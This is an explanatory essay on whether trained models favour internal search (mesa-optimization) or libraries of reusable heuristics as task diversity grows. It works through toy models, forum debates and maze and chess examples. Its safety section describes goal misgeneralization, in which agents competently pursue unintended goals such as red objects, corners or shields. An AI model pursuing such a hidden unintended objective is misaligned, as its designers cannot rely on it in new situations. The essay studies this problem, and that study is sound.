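# Can a library of reusable heuristics keep pace as tasks grow more diverse?

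## Two ways a trained model can handle many tasks

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training process, usually gradient descent, starts with random weights and repeatedly changes them a little to reduce the model's error on the training examples. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so the model uses the same ones for every task, from translating a letter to playing chess. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their designers intend, disagree about what the weights come to encode as the range of tasks widens. They might encode a large stock of learned rules, or a general procedure that works out what to do each time.

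### Two maze solvers

Two networks could each take an image of a maze and output a route to the exit, but find the route differently. One has stored rules, such as "at a T-junction with the exit up and to the right, turn right". When a junction matches a rule, the network outputs that turn without evaluating the other direction. The other network internally generates several possible routes, checks which ones reach the exit, and outputs the shortest of those.

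A *heuristic* is a fixed learned rule, like those in the rule-based network, that maps features of a situation to an output without comparing alternatives. A *skill* is a heuristic or small learned procedure that is useful on more than one task, and a model's *library* is all the skills in its weights. *Search* means generating candidate actions or plans at run time and picking one by a criterion represented in the system.

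Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the training process the *base optimizer* because it searches through possible weights. A trained model that also performs search, or another form of optimization, is a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" is their opposite of "meta"). They compare training to biological evolution, which produced both plants that carry out ready-made heuristics and human brains that plan.

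The distinction concerns internal structure, which behaviour alone may not reveal. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle but runs no optimization algorithm; the person who designed it did the optimizing. Similarly, *Searching for Search* (2022), a post written at the AI company Conjecture, notes that a memorized book of the best chess openings can produce the same moves as a program that calculates them.

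A trained network's behaviour can provide evidence about the procedure it uses. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) compares a trained maze solver called DT-Net with dead-end filling, a standard procedure that blocks off dead ends until only the route remains. Across 143,000 mazes, the outputs matched 98.8% of the time. The two also made the same mistake in mazes with loops, where both left the loops in their answers. Shared mistakes are much better evidence of a shared procedure than shared successes, because any competent solver gets the easy mazes right. They suggest that DT-Net follows a fixed procedure that never weighs one route against another, though the comparison supports this only for mazes that start at a dead end. Another network, PI-Net, agreed with dead-end filling far less often, although most of its disagreements were small.

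The boundary between search and heuristics is also less sharp than in the example of the two imaginary solvers. An image classifier narrows a huge space of possible pictures down to one label, yet *Searching for Search* notes that this does not seem to be the kind of optimization people have in mind. Human planners seldom list complete solutions. They often work from constraints, such as that any long trip will probably need a flight and a way to the airport. The definition of search above covers the clear cases, but some learned algorithms will be hard to classify as either search or a heuristic.

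### Bits of optimization

Both maze solvers have to pick a good route out of a much larger number of bad ones. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a unit for this. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, compare that with the number of all possible outcomes, and take a logarithm:

bits = log₂(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

Each bit halves the number of options. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), achieving the second-best of eight outcomes counts as 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good and halving eight twice gives two. A maze with 20 two-way junctions in a row has 2²⁰ possible sequences of turns, about a million. If only one of them reaches the exit, picking it takes 20 bits.

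The figure measures how small the target is, not how much work went into hitting it. That work can happen at two different times. According to Hubinger and colleagues, the base optimizer can do it during training, by tuning the weights until the rules produce the correct turns, or the learned model can do it at run time. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers did their work once, while the program had to optimize every game individually.

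Each option has a drawback. A chess program that looks ahead may be far shorter than a book of openings, but looking up a stored move is quicker. Developers of many 2019 models used vastly more computation to train them than to run them, and Hubinger and colleagues thought this favoured networks of highly tuned heuristics. They then built a toy model of how the balance between the two options shifts as tasks become more diverse.

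### Power laws, Zipf distributions and scaling laws

A quantity y follows a *power law* in x when y = Cx^(−α), with C and α constant. Doubling x then multiplies y by 2^(−α), whatever the starting value of x, and a plot with logarithmic axes shows a straight line of slope −α. Quantities with power-law distributions vary enormously. Newman (2005), in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, contrasts the populations of American towns with human heights. The largest town has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest, while the tallest man on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest. Newman warns that few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range and that other skewed curves can resemble one.

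A *Zipf distribution* is a power law relating an item's frequency to its rank. The k-th most frequent item has a frequency proportional to k^(−s). For words in a text, s is close to 1, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, and the third about a third as often. In the Brown Corpus, which contains roughly a million words of American English, "the" appears 69,971 times and "of" 36,411 times. "And", in third place, appears 28,852 times, compared with the roughly 23,300 expected if s were exactly 1.

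Such a distribution has a *long tail* of rare items that together make up a considerable share of the total. With s = 1 and 100,000 items, the most common 1,000 account for about 62% of all occurrences and the other 99,000 for the remaining 38%. Real text fits only approximately. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016) tested three versions of the law on more than 30,000 texts, and the most successful version fitted just over 40% of them. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws are Determined by the Expansion into the Adjacent Possible* (2018) reports that frequencies also fall off more steeply among very rare words. Assuming that tasks follow a Zipf distribution because words do therefore involves two approximations, that words follow the law and that tasks are distributed like words, and both matter most for the rarest items.

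A *scaling law* is a regular relation, usually a power law, between a model's loss and its number of parameters (its weights), its training data or its training compute. Loss measures error, which for a language model means how badly it predicts the next piece of text. If the exponent for compute is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. This cuts the loss by 11%, and the next tenfold increase cuts it by another 11%. A Zipf distribution differs from a scaling law because it describes how often things occur. The scaling curve does not show what a model learned as its loss fell, though one theory, the quantization model, links the curve to a Zipf distribution over separate skills.

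### Why the answer matters for safety

A model that searches needs a criterion for choosing, which training sets only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Training could produce a mesa-optimizer whose criterion is "reach a door" or "reach something red", since both earn full reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the red-seeking agent would plan an efficient route to the wrong object. They call the model's own criterion the *mesa-objective*, and the task of matching it to the training objective *inner alignment*. The worry is that in unfamiliar situations the model will still search competently but pursue the wrong objective.

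A collection of heuristics may have no single objective, because each rule has its own trigger and no part of the system has to rank outcomes overall. That would remove the worry about a hidden mesa-objective, but the library could still be unsafe because heuristics can also generalize badly.

In the Alignment Forum post *Malign generalization without internal search*, Barnett makes this argument with a simulated lunar lander, trained with a landing pad that is always red. The resulting agent has three rules: use one thruster setting when red ground is to the left, the mirrored setting when it is to the right, and equal thrust when it is directly below. The agent doesn't compare alternatives. If someone then paints a crater red and the pad blue, the lander steers competently into the crater. Barnett adds that an outer layer of such rules could call very powerful subroutines, some of which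 might search, for example for the fastest route to Paris, but the fault would still lie in the rules that decide which subroutine to run.

Replying under Barnett's post, Evan Hubinger described this as optimization with an objective that switches from case to case, and thought such an objective would be fairly easy to read out of a network. Barnett answered that an objective full of special cases explains no more than the source code does, and that inspection tools built to find one well-defined objective would miss the fault. In another reply, Hubinger said, with considerable uncertainty, that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk probably need optimization. That would be reassuring about models that rely on heuristics, but not if a library of heuristics can become as capable as a model that searches.

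Later work has mostly defined the failure by behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) says that a model misgeneralizes its goal when it keeps its capabilities in a new setting but acts consistently with an unintended goal, whether or not it represents any goal internally. In one experiment, agents gathered apples and picked up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in 200-step tests after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters and did not make this mistake. More varied training prevented the mistake in this experiment, so task diversity does more than influence a model's internal design.

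Training can fail to correct a wrong goal when the situations that expose it are rare. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner earns nearly the same reward as going to the cheese. They prove that if the situations that distinguish the two goals make up no more than a share ε of training, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can still score within ε of the best possible average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training that accepts a 1% shortfall may therefore accept a corner-seeking mouse if the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of mazes. The proof does not depend on whether the policy searches, so it applies equally to a library of heuristics.

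Trained networks also don't divide neatly into those with one goal and those with none. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network trained with cheese always near the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network went to it in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others. Three measures of distance predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, against 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", and the researchers concluded that the network has several goals that depend on context. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found more consistent behaviour in 108 agents trained to reach particular coloured shapes. When each agent was offered pairs of objects, a single score per object predicted which one it would reach more often in about 90% of held-out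 test pairs, although training had never required the agents to choose between objects. Such consistent choices could come from a criterion inside a search process or from rules that respond more strongly to some shapes than to others.

### The question and the two answers

Let N be *task diversity*, the number of task instances that need different behaviour. Training budget and model capacity are both limited. The question is what kind of model the training process favours as N grows.

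One way to handle many tasks is to search. If every new task needs its own heuristic, the amount of tuning grows with the number of tasks, N, while a search procedure can fit its output to each case as it arrives, including cases that never came up in training. The other way is to reuse heuristics. Tasks overlap, so a model can handle a new one by *composition*, combining several skills that each serve other tasks as well, and a modest library might then cover a very large N. On this view, even a very general model could turn out to be what *Searching for Search* calls "a giant bag of heuristics". A single model can also do both, as Barnett's imagined agent does when its rules call search routines, so the disagreement is about how much a model relies on each as N increases.

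## The case for search: tuning effort is spread thin

Hubinger and colleagues base their first argument for search on the premise that a system needs some minimum number of bits of optimization to perform reliably at a given level. Either the base optimizer or the model can supply those bits. The base optimizer has to find rules that will work in every situation the model might encounter, while a model that searches only has to find a good action for its current situation. Their toy model expresses this difference as a formula.

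### The toy model

Imagine an environment with N task instances, each of which needs its own policy, meaning its own way of choosing actions. Over the whole of training, the base optimizer can apply P bits of optimization, an amount roughly proportional to the number of training steps. Part of this goes into building a searcher. A searcher that contributes x bits to each instance costs f(x) bits of training, which leaves P − f(x) for tuning heuristics. No heuristic helps with more than one instance, so the base optimizer has to divide the remainder N ways:

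bits per instance = (P − f(x))/N + x

The second term isn't divided by N because the searcher applies all x bits to each instance it faces. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training finds the x that maximizes the sum, with f(x) no greater than P.

Making the searcher one bit stronger gives every instance a full bit, while one more bit of tuning adds an average of only 1/N of a bit per instance. Another bit of search is therefore worthwhile as long as it requires fewer than N bits of training, and this limit rises with every task added to the environment.

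The paper does not specify the form of f, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², so that each further bit of search takes more effort than the last. The slope of the sum is 1 − 2x/N, which reaches zero at x = N/2. Since x² cannot exceed 10,000, x stops rising with N at 100.

| Instances (N) | Search (bits) | Tuning (bits per instance) | Total | Total with tuning alone |
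|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With 10 instances, the model consists almost entirely of heuristics, and search barely improves the total. Search overtakes tuning at 116 instances, and from 200 on, the whole budget goes to search. At 1,000 instances, a model without search would have only 10 bits per instance, a tenth of what the searcher provides.

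For any f that rises with x, not only x², the best x never falls as N grows. But how much search and tuning each contribute depends heavily on f. If each further bit of search doubled the effort required, so that f(x) = 2^x, search would contribute only 7.2 bits at N = 100, against 98.6 from tuning. Even at N = 1,000 the two would be close, with 10.5 bits from search and 8.6 from tuning.

The training budget P does not appear in x = N/2, so increasing it does not change the searcher until x reaches its cap. If P rises to a million and N stays at 100, search still contributes 50 bits, but tuning contributes 9,975 instead of 75, and search does not take over completely until N reaches 2,000. The argument therefore depends on diversity relative to the training budget. Developers have been increasing both, so we can't tell from the growing range of tasks alone whether the balance has moved toward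 search or tuning.

### What the model takes for granted

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable simplifying assumptions. The most important is the division by N, which is correct only if every instance needs a completely distinct policy. If tasks share policies, one bit of tuning can serve many of them, which is the starting point of the case for reuse.

N is also hard to determine. One environment might have the same broad features every time but random details. Another might contain two very different kinds of situation, with little variation within each. It is unclear which has the larger N. The paper suggests holding diversity constant at every level of detail except one and asking what happens as diversity at that level varies.

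The paper also assumes that f does not depend on N, on the grounds that an optimization algorithm looks much the same wherever it runs. When Hubinger and colleagues posted the argument on the Alignment Forum, one commenter called this blatantly false. A practical searcher gets much of its efficiency from knowledge of its domain. Finding the longest path through a network, for example, is intractable in general but easy if the links run one way and never form a loop. A searcher that has to exploit many such structures needs a trick for each.

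One of the paper's authors conceded that f obviously varies with the environment, but defended a weaker claim, that environments differ mainly in how much optimization they need and much less in how hard a searcher is to build. The commenter had the opposite intuition, "quite strongly", and neither side offered measurements. The disagreement matters because if f grew in proportion to N, N would cancel out of the trade-off and greater diversity would no longer push x upwards.

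The model is also a worst-case one, in that training maximizes the performance guaranteed on every instance. According to a footnote in the paper, the argument also works for average performance, although averages raise new questions when some tasks are far more common than others.

According to another footnote, the model's computing power limits x. That limit could be low, because a blind search, which generates candidates at random and checks them, needs about 2^x tries to deliver x bits. Twenty bits take about a million tries. The 50 bits in the second row of the table would take about a quadrillion (10¹⁵), so a search that delivers them has to be much more efficient than random guessing. If run-time computing limited x to 20 bits in the illustration, tuning would still contribute 96 bits at N = 100 and 9.6 at N = 1,000.

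Gradient descent might also never build a search algorithm, however good the finished version would be. It moves in small steps, each of which usually has to reduce the loss, and Hubinger and colleagues note that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance.

### Unfamiliar situations

The formula counts only instances that occur in training, so it leaves out one advantage of search. A searcher can adapt to a new situation immediately, while the base optimizer can repair a failed heuristic only afterwards, through more training. In the paper's comparison with evolution, plants have only simple policies because evolution's optimization was spread over a huge range of circumstances. Animals with nervous systems do some of the optimization themselves, using information about where they are and what is happening around them.

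The paper's examples from AI are chess, Go and shogi, where the best programs of the time combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search. The forum commenter was not persuaded, and expected AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for all three games, to play very well without its tree search. One of the authors put its strength without the search at around International Master level, which is very good but not superhuman. The commenter replied that a larger network with more training would keep improving, and that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance.

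A third participant in the forum discussion gave a counterexample. Two players take turns adding "A" or "B" to a string of text. After each turn, a cryptographic function called SHA-256 scrambles the string, and the first player wins if the string's first bit after ten turns is a 1. Searching the 1,024 possible sequences of moves is easy, but there is no useful rule of thumb for choosing a letter. The commenter accepted the example and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted he or she could not define the word. Heuristics therefore cannot replace search everywhere. However, cryptographers design functions like SHA-256 to have no regularities that a heuristic could exploit, and most tasks people want done have many.

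### Search as compression

The paper's second argument is about the length of the policy, not the effort of tuning it. Training tends to favour simpler models, partly because of explicit penalties on the weights and partly because of the network's architecture and limited size. A table of correct outputs gets longer with every case it covers. A search procedure can generate the same outputs from a much shorter description, because the base optimizer only has to encode how to look for a good policy.

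The saving is easy to calculate for mazes. A route through 20 two-way junctions takes 20 bits to store, so a thousand such routes take 20,000 bits. If a general maze-solving program took 2,000 bits (again, an invented figure), it would be shorter than the list of routes for more than 100 of these mazes, or the route through a single maze with more than 2,000 such junctions. Hubinger and colleagues note that strong enough pressure for short descriptions could therefore produce a general maze solver even if training contained only one maze. The saving depends on the tasks having something in common, so there would be none for a classifier of random noise.

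Small experiments show that training on more diverse tasks can lead a network to learn a general method instead of memorizing. The experiments involve in-context learning, in which a network picks up a task from worked examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. The network can memorize the training tasks and recognize which one the examples come from, or it can learn a method that also works on new tasks. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), a model with a task diversity of 10 got worse on new data as training continued, while one with a diversity of 100 kept improving. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that networks shift sharply from memorizing to generalizing as diversity rises, and that this shift does not depend on which tasks the researchers use for testing.

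*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains the switch as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorizing almost always gives a lower loss on the training data, but it is the more complex solution when there are many tasks. At low and medium diversity, the lower loss outweighs the complexity penalty as training goes on, and the network memorizes. At high diversity, the penalty delays memorization for so long that the network keeps its general method. Longer training thus favors memorization, just as a larger P in the toy model went into tuning. Wider networks also memorized more.

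These results support the claim that diversity favours general methods, which is weaker than the claim that it favours search. A general method can be compact without being a search. Fitting a line to a set of points, for example, takes a direct calculation that works for any points and never compares candidate lines.

### The price of search at run time

A short program can be extremely slow. Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on description length to favour search and a penalty on running time to disfavour it, since the base optimizer could reduce running time by working out heuristics in advance. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, argues that limits on computation matter much more in modern deep learning than pressure for short programs.

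The usual measure of a program's simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. It doesn't include running time. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until the items are in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it would need about 2.4 quintillion shuffles on average to sort a list of 20 different items. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's, so they may expect gradient descent to produce short programs too.

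Gradient descent works within fixed limits on computation and memory. Vendrov imagines a network limited to 50 serial steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. If evaluating one candidate took a million of those operations, the network could evaluate 5,000 candidates, or about 12 bits of blind search, and would have no computation left for anything else. Using the same computation on a larger set of heuristics might well give better answers. Vendrov thinks training could easily produce "a diffuse bundle of heuristics", or something for which people have no good intuitions.

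Vendrov allowed for exceptions. Randomized mazes have few regularities for a heuristic to exploit, so search loses little by ignoring them, and the bias towards simplicity could be enough to favor it. Evolution is another special case because it has to encode its designs in a small genome, while gradient descent sets every weight directly. The argument also allows for control systems such as a thermostat, which compares the actual temperature with the desired one and acts on the difference without generating any alternatives.

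### General-purpose search

Vendrov's calculation counts most against a search that generates complete plans and tests them one by one. John Wentworth replied within days that efficient search seldom works that way. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, Wentworth (2022) defines *general-purpose search* as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal.

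One example is a trip to the grocery store. There are plenty of stores but few free hours in the week, so it makes sense to check the calendar before picking a store. Frozen food has to go straight home, which favours a time near the end of the day. Each consideration rules out an enormous number of plans before the person has thought any of them through.

Looking at the calendar first is a heuristic, and if every new problem required new heuristics, the effort of tuning them would return. Wentworth's first answer is that there are general methods for generating heuristics. The best understood is *problem relaxation*, which means ignoring most of the constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using its solution as a guide to the full problem. In a maze, for example, if you ignore the walls, the shortest route from any point is a straight line to the exit, and the length of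 that line is a rough estimate of the real distance. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, uses estimates of this kind to decide which partial routes to extend first. The same method works on a calendar or a road map.

Heuristics also tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Someone short of time should probably decide on the time first, whether they are planning a meeting, a workout or a vacation. Straight-line distance is a decent guide for road trips between most pairs of cities. One set of heuristics can therefore serve many goals, and Wentworth's searcher contains something much like a library of skills, with a planner that uses them.

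The second answer is that a planner can use the same search procedure recursively. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento and from Sacramento to Seattle. Each of these is another route-finding problem, so the same procedure can solve it with different start and end points. A network that reuses one procedure has a much shorter description than a network with a separate procedure for each kind of subproblem. Wentworth therefore thinks the preference for compact models favours a search process that accepts any goal of the right type over one with a single built-in goal.

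Some of the disagreement was about what "search" means. Vendrov considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. A* may evaluate millions, while a person solving a problem may consider a few dozen and otherwise rely on abstractions and analogies. Wentworth counts both as search. By Vendrov's definition, which is closer to the one in the previous section, a planner that works mainly by eliminating constraints lies between the two maze solvers.

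But the reply also changed Vendrov's mind. In a comment under Wentworth's post, Vendrov agreed that general methods for generating heuristics were a strong reason to expect training to produce something like A*, despite the computation it requires. Vendrov also accepted the argument from recursion, but only for recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, pass their input once through a fixed series of layers. That restriction now matters much less, because reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate text before they answer, and every new piece of text goes through the same weights again. This lets a transformer return to a subproblem with the same weights, over far more than 50 serial steps.

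### Small weights or short programs

Vendrov did not concede the compression argument. Many training runs use weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero and so favours networks with a low *L2 norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In the comment under Wentworth's post, Vendrov attributed large networks' ability to generalize to this preference for small weights, not to a preference for short programs. A network with small weights need not correspond to a short program, since a million tiny random numbers have a small norm but can't be described more briefly than by listing them.

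As evidence, Vendrov pointed to distillation, in which developers train a small network to imitate a large one. If training favoured short programs, developers should be able to shrink GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, by a factor of 10 to 100. Vendrov estimated that they could shrink it by a factor of about two. That estimate is now a poor guide to how small a capable model can be, because models with fewer than 10 billion parameters have overtaken GPT-3 on standard tests, though mostly by training on more data.

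Lucius Bushnaq, replying in the same thread, questioned the inference, arguing that a network can have a lot of freedom in its weights without containing weights that developers could delete. He also had preliminary mathematics suggesting that a low norm and a short description might be roughly equivalent, which Vendrov said would be "definitely a crux".

Technical papers have since addressed the question. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) shows that there are training objectives for transformers with guarantees analogous to those of Kolmogorov complexity. It also describes a remaining gap between this theory and the objectives people use in practice, so it gives little reason to think ordinary training already selects for short programs. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) equates the two quantities that Vendrov wanted to keep separate. But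 its result is about the smallest possible norm, so it helps the compression argument only to the extent that gradient descent gets close to that minimum. Even then, Vendrov's other objection would stand, because a short program can still be too slow to run.

### When the heuristics no longer fit

Memory also limits the size of a collection of heuristics. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, a forum post about the goals of advanced agents, grants that simple heuristics often work as well as deliberate planning and run much faster. It then describes a hypothetical environment too diverse for any adequate set of heuristics to fit in the agent's memory. The agent would have to create new ones at run time, so training would have to build a generator of heuristics. In the post's account, this generator controls the existing heuristics and can suppress or edit them when they stop working.

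A commenter under the post accepted the generator but saw no need to put it in charge. An ordinary heuristic, such as "in a strange situation, stop and think", could call the generator as a temporary subroutine. The agent would store any new heuristics the generator produced and carry on. Search would then run only when the library had a gap, and each run would make the library a little more complete. How often search runs depends on how many situations one stored heuristic can cover, which the toy model fixed at one.

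## The case for reuse: many tasks from few skills

People who expect trained models to consist mostly of heuristics reject the toy model's assumption that every task needs its own policy. They think the important number is how many different skills the tasks require, which may be far smaller than the number of tasks. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* argued that heuristics take less compute to run than search. If tasks share skills, heuristics may also be easy to learn.

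### Objections from the forum thread

One commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), the forum version of Hubinger and colleagues' argument, cited pretraining in raising this objection. Developers often train a model on a broad range of data and then *fine-tune* it on a specific task with far fewer examples. The commenter thought, without being completely sure, that having more tasks makes the shared pretraining more worthwhile, the opposite of the toy model's prediction, because "the tasks don't require completely distinct policies". The commenter gave the example of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which handled many tasks with a single policy of predicting text.

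GPT-2 is weaker evidence for reuse than it seems, because every network uses one set of weights for all its tasks, and those weights could still contain a separate rule for each. Fine-tuning is better evidence. If tasks shared nothing, training on a thousand of them wouldn't help with the next one, and a pretrained model would need as many examples as a model trained from scratch. In practice it needs far fewer, so the policies for language tasks are not completely distinct. This doesn't show whether the tasks share a stock of skills or something else, such as a general method of learning or searching.

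The commenter who expected AlphaZero to play well without its tree search thought that all the world's computing resources would be enough to train a very large bundle of heuristics to play chess well. With unlimited time and space, the commenter added, a learning agent could store the best move for every position. The post's authors responded with a footnote limiting their claim to reasonable computational constraints. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, so no real network could store a move for each. A bundle of heuristics that fits in a computer has to apply the same rules to enormous numbers of positions, so the claim about chess depends on reuse.

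One of the authors suspected that AlphaZero's network was already doing some search internally, apart from the tree search around it. The commenter predicted that any such internal search would disappear in a larger network with the same training. Playing strength alone can't test this prediction. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, a 2024 paper from Google DeepMind, describes a network that reached grandmaster strength in online blitz chess. "Without search" here means without a tree search around the network, which may still search internally.

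The same commenter questioned how well search copes with unfamiliar situations. Search requires a set of options, a prediction of what each would lead to, and an estimate of how good those results would be. AlphaZero's tree search gets the first two from the exact rules of the game. A learned searcher would have to produce all three itself, and errors in any of them could lead to bad choices. The developers of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, did not use AlphaZero's approach and left most of the optimization to training. The commenter allowed that these networks might contain a search process that nobody had found. The commenter claimed only that heuristics can be enough, and still expected the best chess program at any level of computing power to combine learned heuristics with a small hand-written search.

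### The hash game and "realistic" tasks

Reuse fails in the SHA-256 game. In a one-player version, the player starts with a random string and makes all ten choices between "A" and "B". About half of the 1,024 possible sequences should win, because the final bit is as likely to be 1 as 0, so winning takes only one bit of optimization. A searcher that tests ten random sequences will fail to find a winner about once in a thousand games.

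A library of heuristics can't supply even that one bit. A sequence that wins from one starting string has only an even chance of winning from another, so tuning on the first string doesn't help with the second. Every instance of this game needs its own policy, so dividing by N, as the toy model does, is correct. The searcher still reuses one skill, which is computing SHA-256 to test a sequence.

After limiting the claim about heuristics to "realistic" tasks, the commenter became less sure that the one-player game was beyond a network. In the limit, a network could memorize every answer, and it might be somewhat accurate without doing so. Neither possibility helps much, because 256-bit starting strings would mean memorizing 2²⁵⁶ answers, and beating chance without memorization would require an exploitable regularity in SHA-256.

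Another participant suggested machine learning as a realistic task that seems hard without search. The commenter answered that humans learn reasonably well without searching, at least on some definitions of search. The other participant described watching a child play logic puzzles. At first the child needed a lot of random trial and error, backtracking whenever an attempt failed. With practice, the child recognized solutions earlier and sometimes saw them immediately. The trial and error returned when the puzzles became harder or changed in kind. On this account, search solves unfamiliar puzzles and practice turns the solutions into skills, so the amount of search still needed depends on how often something truly unfamiliar comes up.

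The participant also asked why it mattered whether heuristics are enough. The commenter answered that a capable system without one identifiable objective might be more dangerous or safer than a clean mesa-optimizer. It might be more dangerous, for example, because its objectives could change.

### Counting combinations

Suppose a library contains 100 skills and each task uses three of them in order, with repeats allowed. There are then 100 × 100 × 100, or one million, possible sequences. In general, M skills in sequences of length d give M^d combinations. With three skills per task, a library ten times as large covers a thousand times as many tasks, so 1,000 skills would be enough for a billion tasks. With six skills per task, ten skills would be enough for a million tasks.

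These figures are upper limits. Many sequences make no sense, and others produce much the same result. Summarizing a report and then translating the summary into French, for example, is nearly the same task as translating the report and then summarizing it. If order never mattered and no skill could appear twice, 100 skills would give 161,700 combinations of three instead of a million. That is still a lot for a small library, but the count doesn't show that these combinations include the tasks people want done.

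### The toy model with shared skills

The toy model needs only a small change to allow for sharing. Let M be the number of skills and d the number that each task uses. The base optimizer now divides its tuning among M skills instead of N tasks, and each task benefits from d of them:

bits per task = d(P − f(x))/M + x

As before, P is the training budget, x is the number of bits that search contributes, and f(x) is the training needed to build the searcher. The number of tasks no longer appears. Another bit of search is worthwhile only if it requires fewer than M/d bits of training, whereas the limit without sharing was N.

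In the earlier illustration, P = 10,000 and f(x) = x². If 100 skills in sequences of three cover a million tasks, the best value of x is M/(2d), or about 17. Each task then gets about 17 bits from search and 292 from its three skills, for a total of about 308. If the million tasks shared nothing, the whole budget would go to search and each task would get 100 bits. Without search, the shared skills would still provide 300 bits per task, compared with a hundredth of a bit for separately tuned policies.

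The library's size now has the effect that N had before. Every task in the table uses three skills, and only the number of skills in the library varies.

| Skills (M) | Possible tasks (M³) | Search (bits) | Skills (bits per task) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27,000 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 1 million | 16.7 | 291.7 | 308.3 |
| 300 | 27 million | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| 600 | 216 million | 100 | 0 | 100 |

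Sharing therefore delays the shift to search but doesn't prevent it. Search overtakes tuning at 347 skills, and at 600 it uses the whole budget. If new tasks keep requiring new skills, M rises and the original argument applies again. If they mostly recombine old skills, N can grow enormously without changing the balance between search and tuning.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues proposed that developers might make mesa-optimizers less likely by restricting the range of tasks, for instance by building many specialized AI services instead of one general system. If tasks share skills, restricting the number of tasks would achieve little unless it also reduced the number of skills they require.

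The new formula also makes generous assumptions. One is that the contributions of different skills add up. Two skills that each rule out half the options leave a quarter of them if they concern separate choices, but if both rule out the same half, the second adds nothing. The formula's total also grows automatically with the length of the sequence. With 100 skills, raising d from 3 to 10 increases the total from 308 bits to about 1,002, but a ten-step task usually has more places to go wrong and so needs more bits to succeed.

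The formula also assumes that the skills do the entire job and that choosing among them takes no bits, but picking one sequence out of a million takes about 20. Suppose each task needs 20 bits that no other task can use. For a million tasks, tuning would take 20 million bits to provide them, 2,000 times the training budget. A searcher that provides 20 bits takes only 400 bits of training, and the remaining 9,600 would still give each task 288 bits from shared skills. Search can therefore be worthwhile even when shared skills provide most of what a task needs and only a small part is unique to it.

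### Macro-operators and Rubik's Cube

For some problems, a small library provably covers every case. In *Macro-Operators*, Korf (1985) studied programs that learn fixed sequences of moves, called *macro-operators* or macros, and then solve puzzles by looking up the right ones. His main example was the 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube.

A common way to solve a problem is to achieve one subgoal at a time without undoing the earlier ones. This fails on the Cube with single turns, because turning a face to place one piece usually disturbs others that are already in position. A macro can disturb those pieces partway through as long as it puts them back by the end, so a solver that uses complete macros can still achieve the subgoals one at a time.

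The 2×2×2 Cube has eight corner pieces. If you hold one still as a reference, seven remain to be placed. The solver places them in a fixed order and never compares possible moves. It checks where the first piece is and which way it faces, looks up that case in a table, and carries out the macro listed there. It then does the same for the second piece, using a macro that ends with the first one in place, and continues until all seven are correct.

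The table has one entry for each possible case of each piece. The first piece can be in any of seven places and three orientations, which makes 21 cases. The next five pieces have 18, 15, 12, 9 and 6 cases. The last has only one, because the other pieces determine its position and orientation. That makes 82 entries in total. Seven of them need no macro because the piece is already correct, so 75 macros are enough. The table can solve 3,674,160 positions, the product of the case counts. The same method solves the standard 3×3×3 Cube, which has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, with 238 macros.

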